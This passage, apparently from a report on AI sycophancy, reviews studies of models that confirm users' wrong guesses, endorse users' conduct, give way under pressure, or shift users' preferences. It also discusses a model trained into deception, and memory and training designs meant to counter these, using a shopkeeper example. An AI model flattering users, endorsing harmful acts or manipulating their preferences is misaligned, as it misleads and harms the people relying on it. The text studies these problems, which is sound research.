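An assistant usually has to find its own evidence, and the user's belief can interfere with this before the assistant reads anything. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied ten models as they searched small collections of documents about fictional people and events. Each collection contained evidence for both a correct and a wrong answer. In some runs, the user offered the wrong answer as a guess and asked the model to check it. The table compares the results of these runs with those in which the user offered no guess, for four of the models.

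| Model | Correct answers | Runs that found evidence against the guess | Runs that opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 points | −55.5 points | −55.0 points |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 points | −9.5 points | −32.5 points |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 points | 0 | −1.5 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 points | +2.0 points | +0.5 points |

Luna found the opposing evidence much less often, partly because it tended to search for the name the user had suggested. The search tool matched keywords, so Luna may have been repeating the user's words rather than looking for confirmation. Qwen3-Next usually still found the evidence but opened it less often. GLM-5 opened it about as often as before but still gave more wrong answers. Opus 5 showed no measurable harm. In these runs, the guess was in the user's question, not in a stored note.

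An assistant may not open the right page even when a search returns it. When Pagadala and colleagues placed a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron opened a decisive source in only 36–46% of runs. Putting a decisive passage directly into the prompt raised accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 points for Nemotron, compared with an uninformative passage. Even then, Nemotron gave no answer in 19 of 51 runs because it kept searching until it reached its limit. These tests used only about 25 questions per model.

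Search tools add their own biases. Many rank documents by how closely their meaning matches the query, so a question with a false premise tends to bring up documents that share the premise. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Beyond Semantic Relevance*: someone who asks how shark cartilage stops tumours may get pseudoscientific articles that claim to explain it. The bias can also come from what the search model has learned. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) describes a tendency to favour passages that contain an answer the model already presupposes over passages that address the question.

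Sources can also repeat the user's mistake. If the trade magazine copied its advice from the article that first convinced Ana, the assistant gains no new evidence by finding it. People who check claims online face similar problems. In the first experiment in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, searching made people 7.2 percentage points more likely to rate true news as true, but also 5.7 points more likely to rate false or misleading news as true, so it did little to help them tell the two apart.

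### Neutral searches and searches for contrary evidence

The simplest remedy is to word the query neutrally. For Ana, "effect of price cuts on small-shop profit" is better than "why discounts raise profit". A model could also write the query without seeing her notes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) compared different wordings of health questions. Answers were most accurate when the question favoured the correct answer and least accurate when it favoured an incorrect one, with neutral questions in between. Neutral wording therefore makes answers more accurate for users who are wrong, but somewhat less accurate for those who are right.

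Liu and colleagues changed how the system ranks documents. They wrote several distorted versions of each training question, for example by adding a false premise, and scored each document by

s = correct answers / distorted versions

where a model answers each version with that document in its prompt. A small ranking model then learned to predict the score. On 3,610 distorted test questions, answers based on its rankings were 52.6% accurate, compared with 40.9% for a standard ranking model. A simpler ranker trained on the same distorted questions reached 48.0%, so much of the gain came from the training examples. A third of the test distortions were merely irrelevant remarks, such as one about the eyes of the mantis shrimp. The method also needs training questions with known answers.

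A system can also look for evidence against its own answer. In *FVA-RAG* (Ravishankara, 2025), a model drafts an answer and then writes search queries meant to refute it. A separate classifier estimates the probability that each passage found contradicts the draft. If any estimate is at least 50%, the model revises the draft using the new passages. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt models to repeat popular misconceptions, this method was about 80% accurate, compared with 71–74% for two methods that review the evidence without deliberately looking for refutations. Misconceptions suit this method especially well, yet it still got 60 questions wrong that one of the other methods had answered correctly, while doing better than that method on 124. Another limitation is that GPT-4o both wrote and graded the answers.

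Simply telling a model to look for contrary evidence has less predictable effects. When Xiao and Yu did this after the user had guessed wrongly, accuracy rose by 30.1 points for GLM-5 and 23.0 for Qwen3-Next. MiniMax M2.5 opened opposing evidence more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. Telling Qwen3-Next to read at least one source for each candidate answer barely changed its accuracy.

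Evidence chosen to contradict the user's belief also depends on that belief, as in Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle. An assistant that searches for reasons why discounts fail should also run a neutral search, or it may talk Ana out of a profitable sale.

### What a second model adds

A developer can also have a second model check the first one's conclusion. The value of this depends on how often both models make the same mistake. Suppose two judges are each wrong about 10% of yes-or-no claims. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the claims. If their errors always coincide, both are wrong about 10%, and the second judge has added nothing. For any correlation ρ between their errors, with p as the error rate of each judge,

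P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

| Correlation between errors | Both judges wrong | Probability that they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 98.8% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 94.8% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% |

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to judging whether a passage supports a claim. Measured against the majority view of 100 people, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

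9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of similar accuracy who all agreed. The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%, and on two similar tests the best model beat the panel.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They compared 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so replacing both judges with better ones may make them less independent. When one model graded the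 others, it overrated those weaker than itself because it marked wrong answers correct when they matched its own.

The overlap was greater still on questions of Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but there was no way to tell from the vote which model was right.

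Panels of judge models can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. Their votes were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, but the panel outperformed every judge in it. Judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a developer gains more by adding a judge from a new family than by rewording the prompt. Repeated scores from a single model added little in the write-gate tests. In training, a judge model can also leave a gap for the assistant to exploit, as Williams and colleagues' filter did.

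For Ana, giving the second model different evidence would probably help more than choosing a different model. If both models are given only her message about selling 150 units, both may conclude that the discount paid off. If the second is given her accounts instead, without her message or the first model's answer, it is less likely to make the same mistake. But her accounts don't show how many people will come to a sale in February. If both models predict sales of 160 units, they may agree because they learned the same general claims about discounts, and Ana would learn more from the first week's sales.

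## Other people's judgements, and matters on which the user is the authority

Ana can tell from her accounts whether a sale made money, but not whether she was rude to a customer who asked for a bigger discount, or whether she owes her sister an apology for missing a birthday to run the sale. Those answers depend partly on what people expect of one another, so other people's judgements are the best reference available.

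Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study published in *Science*, compared 11 language models with such judgements. They used three collections of text:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with an answer from a Reddit user or a professional columnist.
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all 2,000, the forum's verdict went against the person asking.
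- 6,560 statements that mention a potentially harmful act, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document.

For the advice requests and the harmful acts, a judge model identified the responses that explicitly endorsed or rejected what the user had done. The endorsement rate is the share of these responses that were endorsements. For the forum posts, the models only had to classify the user as in the wrong or not.

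| | People | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 39% | 87% |
| Conflicts where the forum blamed the user | 0% | 51% |
| Harmful acts | no human answers | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues write that the models endorsed users 48% more than people did on the advice requests and 49% more overall, but these figures are percentage points. The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), gives endorsement rates on the advice requests of 39.1% for people and 87.4% on average for the models, so the models endorsed users about 2.2 times as often. The overall 49% seems to be the average of the gaps in the three collections. That makes it a loose comparison with people, because the 0% human rate for the forum posts comes from how the researchers chose them, and the harmful acts had no human answers.

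The rates for advice also leave out answers that took no explicit position on what the user had done, which made up between 57% and 86% of each model's answers and 68.5% of the human ones. When these are included, people endorsed the user in about 12% of answers and the models in about 25%. The models are still about twice as likely to endorse the user, but the gap shrinks to about 13 points.

### What agreeable advice did to people

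Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the differences between the groups that received approval and disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale.

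| | Imagined, tone varied | Imagined, source varied | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Neither measure in the table differed significantly between warm and neutral replies, or between participants who believed a person had written the reply and those who believed an AI had, although participants trusted the AI less.

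Participants also rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the imagined conflicts, they preferred the reply that contradicted the forum, so training on their ratings would move the model away from the human consensus.

The experiment with real conflicts is harder to interpret. The researchers deliberately chose situations in which reasonable people could take either side, so some of the participants who were told they were right probably were. One chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as morally unacceptable, so the difference of 1.04 points is between blanket approval and blanket condemnation. Without a group that received balanced advice or no advice, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval.

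### What a majority can establish

Suppose 500 strangers read Ana's account of her exchange with the customer, and 400 of them think she was rude. Their verdict is close to ground truth on whether most people would find her remark rude, as long as they resemble the people Ana deals with. It is also evidence about whether she behaved wrongly, though how strong depends on how much one thinks a community can get wrong about morality. The votes add no evidence about what the customer actually said, because all the voters read only Ana's account.

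The forum's readers and the models see only the poster's side. Readers can also see one another's comments, so their votes aren't independent. Cheng and colleagues note that the forum reflects the norms of a particular population. They got similar results with judgements from paid online workers, so the finding is less likely to depend on this one forum, but the study was in English and largely reflects American norms.

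A panel of experts can sometimes judge an answer better than a forum majority. If Ana asks whether she may count unsold stock as a cost this year, accountants know rules that most forum users may not. But experts who trained on the same textbooks can make the same mistake, and for many personal questions it isn't clear who the experts are.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, tested for sycophancy without deciding whose norms are right. They took 1,591 conflicts in which the forum had sided with the poster, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's side. The models judged both versions and, on average, told both narrators in 48% of the conflicts that they were not in the wrong. A model with any settled view of a conflict should not change sides when the narrator changes. The test therefore resembles the one that reverses Ana's opinion and keeps October's figures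 the same.

A model could find neither person at fault without contradicting itself, and GPT-4o's retellings may have made some wrongdoers more sympathetic. These possibilities probably don't explain all of the 48%, because the forum had sided against the second narrator in every case.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

A simple count of opinions gives two friends who think alike as much weight as two people who judge independently. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, tries to correct for this. Users write notes that add context to a post, other users rate them, and X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

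The core of the method is a model that predicts each rating:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous rater u tends to be, f_u is the rater's viewpoint, and f_n is how strongly the note appeals to one viewpoint. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint, and the system uses it to decide which notes to show. The system estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone, so it needs no separate data on raters' viewpoints.

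A forum for shopkeepers might use a similar system, with 80 members who love discounts (f_u = 1) and 20 who distrust them (f_u = −1). One member writes a note claiming that discounts pay for themselves, which 90% of the enthusiasts and 10% of the sceptics rate as helpful. Another writes that halving the margin means doubling sales just to break even, and 70% of each group rate that note as helpful. The first note gets more votes, 74 to 70. Leaving out μ and i_u for simplicity, its ratings fit 0.5 + 0.4f_u, while the second note's ratings fit 0.7 with no effect of viewpoint. The second note therefore scores higher on helpfulness, 0.7 to 0.5.

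Agreement across a divide is stronger evidence because it filters out errors that only one side makes, though errors that both sides share remain. If enthusiasts and sceptics both judge a sale by its takings, they may agree on a note that confuses takings with profit. The method can also hide a true note that one side dislikes.

The same reasoning could apply to thumbs-up ratings. If Ana approves of an answer that contradicts her, or shopkeepers with opposite beliefs about discounts approve of the same answer, their approval is better evidence than approval from people who already agreed with it.

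### Paying for honest answers

Another family of methods rewards people for honest answers even when nobody knows the correct one. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how everyone else will answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, write the score for a respondent who gives answer k as

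log(x_k / ȳ_k) + Σ x_j log(y_j / x_j)

where x_k is the share of respondents who gave answer k, ȳ_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that share, and y_j is the respondent's own prediction for answer j. The first term rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

Suppose 100 shopkeepers say whether discounts usually raise profit in shops like Ana's.

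| Answer | Respondents | Their prediction for "yes" | First term | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60 | 85% | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| No | 40 | 70% | +0.70 | +0.68 |

The geometric mean of the predictions is about 79% for "yes" and 20% for "no". "No" is the minority answer, but it is twice as common as people predicted, so those who chose it earn more. A related method, the "surprisingly popular" algorithm, would pick "no" as the group's answer.

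The serum encourages honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. A shopkeeper who has watched a discount lose money will expect that experience to be a little more common than other shopkeepers expect. She should therefore expect the others to underestimate how many people share her answer, so her honest answer is the one most likely to be surprisingly common. The argument requires a large group whose members start from the same assumptions and reason by Bayes' rule.

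The method fails when everyone shares a mistake. If all 100 shopkeepers confuse takings with profit, answer "yes" and predict that everyone else will too, each scores zero and nothing reveals the error. The method can also favour the wrong answer when some shopkeepers know better. Suppose 60 answer "yes" and the other 40 know that this is wrong. If those 40 assume that most others know it too, they may pull the average prediction for "yes" below 60%, which makes "yes" the surprisingly popular answer.

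The serum would also do little to make Ana's ratings more accurate, because she sincerely believes that the discount worked, and a reward for honesty wouldn't change that belief. But a sycophantic model may give an answer that its own knowledge doesn't support, so the serum seems better suited to the model than to the user.

Mytsyk and colleagues used it that way. During training, a model answers the same true-or-false question several times while the user presses for one answer, and each response includes a prediction of how the others will answer. The responses take the place of the shopkeepers, and the truth-serum score is the reward. In the main test, the share of answers that changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training did not require a set of correct answers, but it took considerably more computation than methods that use them.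 When the researchers dropped the prediction term from the score, the improvement disappeared.

All the respondents were copies of one model, so they shared its errors. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that the method elicits what the model believes, which may be wrong. Training may therefore reinforce the model's mistakes, as with consistency training.

### Predicting what a peer will report

Peer prediction scores a report by how much it helps someone predict another person's report. In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted for language models, several models answer a question. A further model, called the expert, estimates how likely one of the answers (the target) is, before and after seeing another (the source). The source earns

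log P(target | source) − log P(target)

Suppose a second bookkeeper will report a loss on Ana's sale, and the expert initially thinks there is a 50% chance of this. If the first bookkeeper's report explains that the margin halved while sales rose by only half, the expert might raise its estimate to 80%, which would give the report a score of 0.47. A vague report that leaves the estimate at 50% would score 0, and a misleading one that lowers it to 30% would score −0.51.

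In peer prediction, the expert doesn't have to know the answer, so it can be a weak model. Qiu and colleagues retrained an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive, using scores from an expert with 135 million parameters. This restored most of the lost truthfulness. Models that judged answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when it was more than 100 times larger than the expert.

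In theory, this method rewards honesty if all the models start from the same assumptions about how answers relate to one another. Qiu and colleagues call this condition unrealistic, but prove that the result still holds approximately without it if the pool of models is large and varied. Variety also matters for the same reason as it did with the shopkeepers. If every other model has learned that discounts pay, an answer that repeats this claim may predict their answers very well.

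*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for economic theory, points out two further weaknesses of the original method. First, a constant answer does at least as well as an honest one unless the person's private information is statistically related to the peer report used for scoring. An AI-assisted attempt to reward honest grading failed for this reason. Second, participants who all settle on the same uninformative answer can sometimes earn as much as honest ones.

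### Questions that Ana can settle

On whether she likes short replies, Ana remains the authority even if 500 strangers prefer long ones.

Tolety, Mika and colleagues, in *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment*, ask whether agreeing with a user is necessarily sycophantic when no true answer exists. It doesn't seem to be for matters of taste. If Ana says that she prefers a green shop front to a blue one, the assistant can help her choose a shade of green. But if she asks which colour will bring in more customers, the question is about other people, and her own preference has little bearing on it. "Green would look better, wouldn't it?" could mean either, so the assistant may have to ask which she means.

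Tolety and colleagues think sycophancy is hardest to detect on subjective questions because there is no answer key. They suggest letting users choose how closely an assistant adapts to them, or showing a contrasting view beside the personalised answer. Their paper reports no experiments, so it can't show whether people would use such controls. They also call it dangerously optimistic to expect users to abandon flattering assistants without help. Cheng and colleagues' study offers some support for this, since participants said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that approved of them, though the study didn't track whether they did.

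### A preference that the assistant helped to create

Suppose Ana used to like a quiet shop with regular customers. After a year of suggestions from her assistant, she has come to enjoy the bustle of a sale. Here is how satisfied she would be with each kind of shop, out of ten, before and after the change:

| | Old preference | New preference |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet shop | 6 | 4 |
| Frequent sales | 3 | 9 |

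Her new preference is real, and she is still the authority on what it is. But an assistant that learns to maximise her eventual satisfaction has an incentive to change her preference, because it can reach 9 by doing so and only 6 by serving the one she started with. Her later approval is a result of that change, so it can't show that the change was good for her.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes such cases. Reinforcement learning usually uses one fixed reward function. Here the reward is R_θ(s, a, s′), where s is the situation, a is the system's action, s′ is the situation that follows, and θ is what the person currently values. The same event can have a different value under a different θ, and the system's actions can change θ.

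The difficulty is deciding which θ should count. If the assistant uses Ana's initial preferences, it treats everything she later learns to love as a mistake. If it uses her final preferences, it may steer her towards whatever is easiest to satisfy. Refusing to influence her at all would rule out most useful advice. The paper compares eight natural definitions of alignment and finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. Judging Ana's case requires information that satisfaction scores don't contain, such as whether she knew the assistant was steering her and would have agreed to it.

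### Goals and momentary wishes

People can also have preferences they would reject on reflection. Ana might tell the assistant to stop bringing up margins because the topic spoils her mood, and mean it, even though she also wants the shop to survive.

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) used 250 scenarios in which a long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference. One model gave advice, and another played a user who pushed back for ten rounds. The adviser gave way to the immediate preference more often as the rounds went on. Adding a profile of the user made no significant difference, but the adviser gave way much more when the user also argued from personal experience and feelings. Kelley and Riedl tested this with only one model, and its prompt explained why an agreeable answer would be tempting,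 so the rates may not carry over to ordinary assistants.

These scenarios stipulate what the user really wants. With Ana, the assistant has to guess, and a guess about what she would want on reflection can justify overruling her on almost anything. It is safer to ask her at a calm moment whether she wants a warning before a sale that looks likely to lose money. If she says yes, a later complaint about margins is a reason to be tactful or brief, and perhaps to ask again. If she says no, the assistant has no better authority on what she wants.

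Kelley and Riedl also studied how a profile changes a single answer. They gave nine models the same questions with and without a random description of the user's age, background and personality. A judge model then compared the two answers, so a score of 50% means the profile made no difference.

| The answer with the profile was | Personal advice | Judging a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| More emotionally validating | 65.8% | 63.8% |
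| More tentative | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| More accepting of the user's framing | 26.8% | 50.9% |

In debates, the models' replies to a user who agreed or disagreed with them were more open and less confident with the profile than without it 70.4% of the time. A paragraph of similar length about Washington, D.C., had no such effect. Kelley and Riedl's explanation is that knowing the user makes a model more independent as an adviser and more accommodating as a peer. That is plausible, but the tasks differed in more than role. In the debates, the model was defending a position the researchers had assigned to it, and being more open is not the same as giving in. On law and philosophy questions with known answers, the profile did not systematically increase sycophancy.

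Kelley and Riedl's result for conflicts seems to contradict Jain and colleagues' finding that profiles led several models to side with the user, but the two studies used profiles differently. Jain and colleagues told the model to personalise its answer, whereas Kelley and Riedl gave their models the profile of an invented stranger and did not tell them to use it.

If the role matters, Ana's authority over tone doesn't have to extend to the facts. She can ask for a cheerful companion and still get the right profit figure. But Kelley and Riedl warn that real users may hear warmth and tentative wording as agreement, so a cheerful assistant may have to state the figure especially plainly.

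### A user who disputes a description

Users cannot settle every claim about themselves alone. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn’t handle the truth about themselves* reports an account from Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive. When ChatGPT's memory was new, the plan was to let users see and edit the profile the system had written of them. People reacted badly to descriptions such as "has narcissistic tendencies", so the profiles had to be hidden, and Parakhin says this led to training that made the model extremely sycophantic. He recalls being upset by his own profile too.

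This is one person's recollection on social media, and OpenAI's own account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update describes a combination of training changes. The angry "No I do not!" in the story is weak evidence either way, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because most people would deny being narcissistic whether or not they were. The system's evidence may be no better, since it consists only of what someone types to a chatbot, often when they want help with their own problems. People who know the user, or a clinician, could judge better.

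Ana's authority over what the assistant stores is separate from her authority over what is true. If she wants a note that she "misjudges profit" removed, the assistant can remove it without concluding that her judgement is sound. It could also keep a fact that both of them can check, such as that she expected a profit in October and her accounts showed a fall. Hiding the profile protected users' feelings but prevented them from correcting real mistakes. According to Parakhin, switching memory off doesn't undo the flattery, because the training changed the model itself.

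### Disagreeing too much

An assistant can also fail by objecting when the user is right. Suppose Ana is right in 80 of every 100 claims she makes. An assistant that always agrees with her is wrong 20 times. Another assistant objects to 14 of her 20 mistakes, but also to 16 of her 80 correct claims. It is wrong 22 times, because it misses 6 mistakes and wrongly objects 16 times. More than half of its objections are unfounded, so Ana would soon learn to ignore them.

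The second assistant may still be worth having if a missed mistake costs her hundreds of euros and a needless objection takes a minute. It would do better to ask what each unit cost before objecting. A test that contains only mistaken users can't detect needless objections; on that test, the second assistant would score 70% and the first zero.

Some of the measures in this field have that weakness. The forum posts that Cheng and colleagues used all come from people whom readers blamed, so a model that condemned everyone would appear free of sycophancy. It would also get a perfect score on the two-sided test in *ELEPHANT*, which counts only the conflicts in which a model clears both narrators. Counting the conflicts in which it blames both would expose the problem. Kelley and Riedl count a challenge to the user's framing as independence, but their measure doesn't record whether the challenge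 was justified. In some of these challenges, the models reinterpreted a person's problem in terms of the personality traits in the profile. Ana could reasonably be annoyed if she asked how to word a sign and got an analysis of her need for approval.

Training can make a model agree with users too much. Tolety and colleagues suggest penalising excessive agreement or rewarding dissent. Like a penalty that would cancel raters' preference for agreement, this works only if the developer knows when the user is wrong.

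Unlike needless disagreement, paternalism can begin with a correct fact. By the earlier estimate, Ana would make €600 in profit from a February sale, compared with €800 at full price. The assistant should tell her this even if she would prefer not to hear it. But she might accept €200 less because she likes a full shop, wants new customers to see the place, or is tired of last year's stock. If she understands the figure and still wants the sale, the assistant has no error to correct and should help her write the sign for it.

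## Memory and training designs that keep approval apart from evidence

Ana's assistant should remember both that she wants a full shop and how much profit she made in October. She can change her wish whenever she likes, but the profit figure should change only if more accurate accounts become available. To keep approval apart from evidence, a system has to preserve this difference when it stores, uses and revises notes, and when it trains on her reactions. The note "The October discount worked" can illustrate each stage, because Ana believes that the discount raised profit but her accounts contradict this.

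### Separate stores and labels

Some memory designs store facts and opinions separately. *Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory with four stores. One holds facts about the world, such as where Alice works, another holds the agent's own actions, such as recommending a park to her, and a third holds neutral summaries of people and things. The fourth holds opinions, each with a date and a confidence score, such as 0.85 for the view that Python is better for data science. None of the eight other systems in the paper's comparison separates facts from opinions.

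Ana's belief has no obvious place in this scheme, because the last store holds the agent's own opinions. A model might file "Ana believes the discount worked" under facts, or it might carelessly leave out Ana and file "the discount worked" there. The design raised a small model's accuracy on questions about long conversations from 39.0% to 83.6%, but a system can answer such questions correctly by accurately recalling a false claim.

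According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), the component that composes answers considers opinions and summaries before raw facts, then saves new opinions to memory. If the assistant had saved the opinion that discounts suit Ana's shop, it might start from that opinion in February and end up more confident of it. Starting from the accounts would be safer for a question about profit.

*Reglos* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) instead labels each entry as the user's belief, an objective fact or something the assistant said. Each entry also includes the messages it came from, when it holds, and when the system learned it. A record for Ana might look like this, with an extra column for what should be able to change each entry.

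| Entry | Label | Source | What can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana wants a full shop | User's preference | Ana's message | Ana |
| Ana believes the October discount worked | User's belief | Ana's message | Ana |
| October's profit was €750, down from €1,000 | Objective fact | Accounts | Corrected accounts |
| The assistant congratulated Ana | Assistant's statement | Assistant's message | Nothing, since it happened |

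With this record, a designer can write a simple rule that lets Ana's reactions update the entries for her preferences and beliefs but not the one for the profit figure. A thumbs-up for the congratulations would not change the profit entry.

The accuracy of the labels depends on the model that assigns them. Yang and colleagues' system often records a preference the user mentioned about a sister or colleague as the user's own, and it answered only 35.4% of questions about other people's preferences correctly. The facts also come from conversations, so an "objective fact" may be only something the user stated as fact. Even a correct label doesn't guarantee a good answer, since notes beginning "User believes" still produced sycophancy in Bensal and colleagues' tests.

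### Requiring outside support before storage

*DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for agents' long-term memory, has admission rules that would probably keep the note about the discount out altogether. Apart from records of particular events, a candidate memory must pass four tests:

- Someone stated or confirmed it explicitly.
- It is about the right person or thing.
- It would change later answers or actions.
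- The system could not easily recover it from documents, tools or public knowledge.

Ana's claim fails the last test if the assistant can open her accounts. The rules also exclude lasting conclusions drawn from a single success or failure, so "discounts raise profit at this shop" would fail even if October had been a good month. The assistant would have to look up the figures each time profit came up, which is slower than reading a note but avoids the risk of retrieving a false one. If Ana hasn't connected her accounts, her claim might pass because it is hard to recover elsewhere.

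Other gates check each part of a note's meaning separately. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) splits each memory into the claims that must all hold for it to be true. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires a move, a job, and evidence that the job caused the move. "The October discount raised profit" requires that Ana ran a discount, that profit rose, and that the discount was the reason. Ana's message is good evidence that she ran the discount, but checking that profit rose requires the accounts, and checking the cause requires some idea of what she would have earned at full price.

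In Liu and Zhao's audit, models did this kind of checking poorly. Of 391 real memories, 78 contradicted the earlier conversations or lacked support in them, and the three models that acted as gates admitted between 59% and 89% of such memories. When Qwen3-30B searched more of the history and checked each part, its rate fell from 84.6% to 76.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Like Zhang and Li's gate, even a perfect version of this check could confirm only what people had said.

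Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, instead ask how many separate origins a claim has. Their gate works like this:

1. It gathers similar observations into one candidate memory and keeps a record of their sources.
2. It groups observations that share a source, prompt, tool or earlier event, so that copies don't count as extra votes.
3. It searches for counterevidence and checks where the claim applies.
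4. It stores the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person.

Ana's message, her thumbs-up, the assistant's congratulations and its later suggestion of another discount all have the same origin, so they amount to one observation, although a system that counted each separately would record four.

In synthetic tests, the gate reduced the share of stored memories that were false from 59.7% to 4.0%, while storing 96% of the good ones. But those tests contained the signals the gate looks for. Qi and colleagues also tried it on 120 candidate memories that people had judged, taken from their own project's records.

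| Rule for storing | False among those stored | Good memories stored automatically | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store every candidate | 44.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Check source and scope | 37.1% | 98.5% | 4.2% |
| Group by origin | 3.2% | 44.8% | 69.2% |
| Ask GPT-5.5 to judge | 9.7% | 97.0% | 37.5% |
| Send everything without independent support to a person | 3.3% | 88.1% | 49.2% |

The last rule is much simpler than the gate and did better overall. In a harder test, the researchers picked 133 candidates that seemed important or doubtful from the records of outside coding agents. Human reviewers found none of them safe to store automatically. Eleven had passed a check for verification, but the supposed proof was usually something like routine output from a testing program or the agent's own commentary. The reviewers' first verdicts matched only 58.6% of the time, and most disagreements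 were about whether to reject a candidate or look into it further.

All the safer rules rely on someone to review doubtful cases. Ana's assistant has no staff reviewers, so Ana will probably have to review them herself. The assistant should ask her for October's costs rather than her opinion.

A gate can also rely on the source's reputation. *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested this by giving a system ten correct facts and 40 distractors. A model using the memory was right 13.3% of the time when the system stored everything, and 100% of the time when a reputation gate let in only the ten correct facts and two to four distractors. The test shows that a good reputation score can be very useful, but not how to get one for Ana. A single score would probably be high, because she is right about her own tastes and most of her shop, so the gate would let through her claim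 about profit. She would need a separate score for each subject, based on outside checks rather than on how pleasant her feedback was.

### A log that keeps the reasons

A gate decides only once, often before the best evidence exists. For example, Ana's October accounts close after the conversation in which she praises the discount. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Closing the Feedback Loop* by attaching a log to every rule an agent learns. After each batch of results, one model compares the agent's reasoning with and without the rules and judges which rules helped. Another adds these verdicts to the logs and proposes new rules. A third retires rules with consistently bad records and writes guidance on which of the remaining rules to prefer. The system only adds to the logs and keeps those of retired rules.

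For the rule "discounts raise profit at this shop", the log might contain:

- October: Ana says that the discount paid off. This is an opinion and doesn't count as a result.
- Early November: the accounts show a profit of €750, compared with €1,000 in September. The margin at full price was €10. This counts against the rule.

One bad month may not justify dropping the rule, but it is enough to stop the assistant from stating it as a fact. Suppose Ana then finds a supplier who charges €25 per unit instead of €40. Her margin rises to €25, or €20 with the discount. If a discount again raised sales from 100 units to 150, profit would rise from €2,500 to €3,000. A note with only the conclusion that discounts lose money would now mislead the assistant, but the log records that the earlier loss happened at a margin of €10, so the assistant can see why the old result may no longer apply.

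Cui and colleagues point out that if a belief's confidence score falls from 0.85 to 0.55, the score doesn't show which facts caused the fall or under what conditions.

The system's task in the test was to predict whether the shares of five large US companies would rise or fall over five days. The agent learned from charts covering 2013 to 2016 and then made predictions for 2017.

| Memory | Correct predictions |
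|---|---|
| None | 51.2% |
| Every rule kept | 46.3% |
| Rules scored and rewritten | 51.1% |
| Full system with logs | 56.5% |

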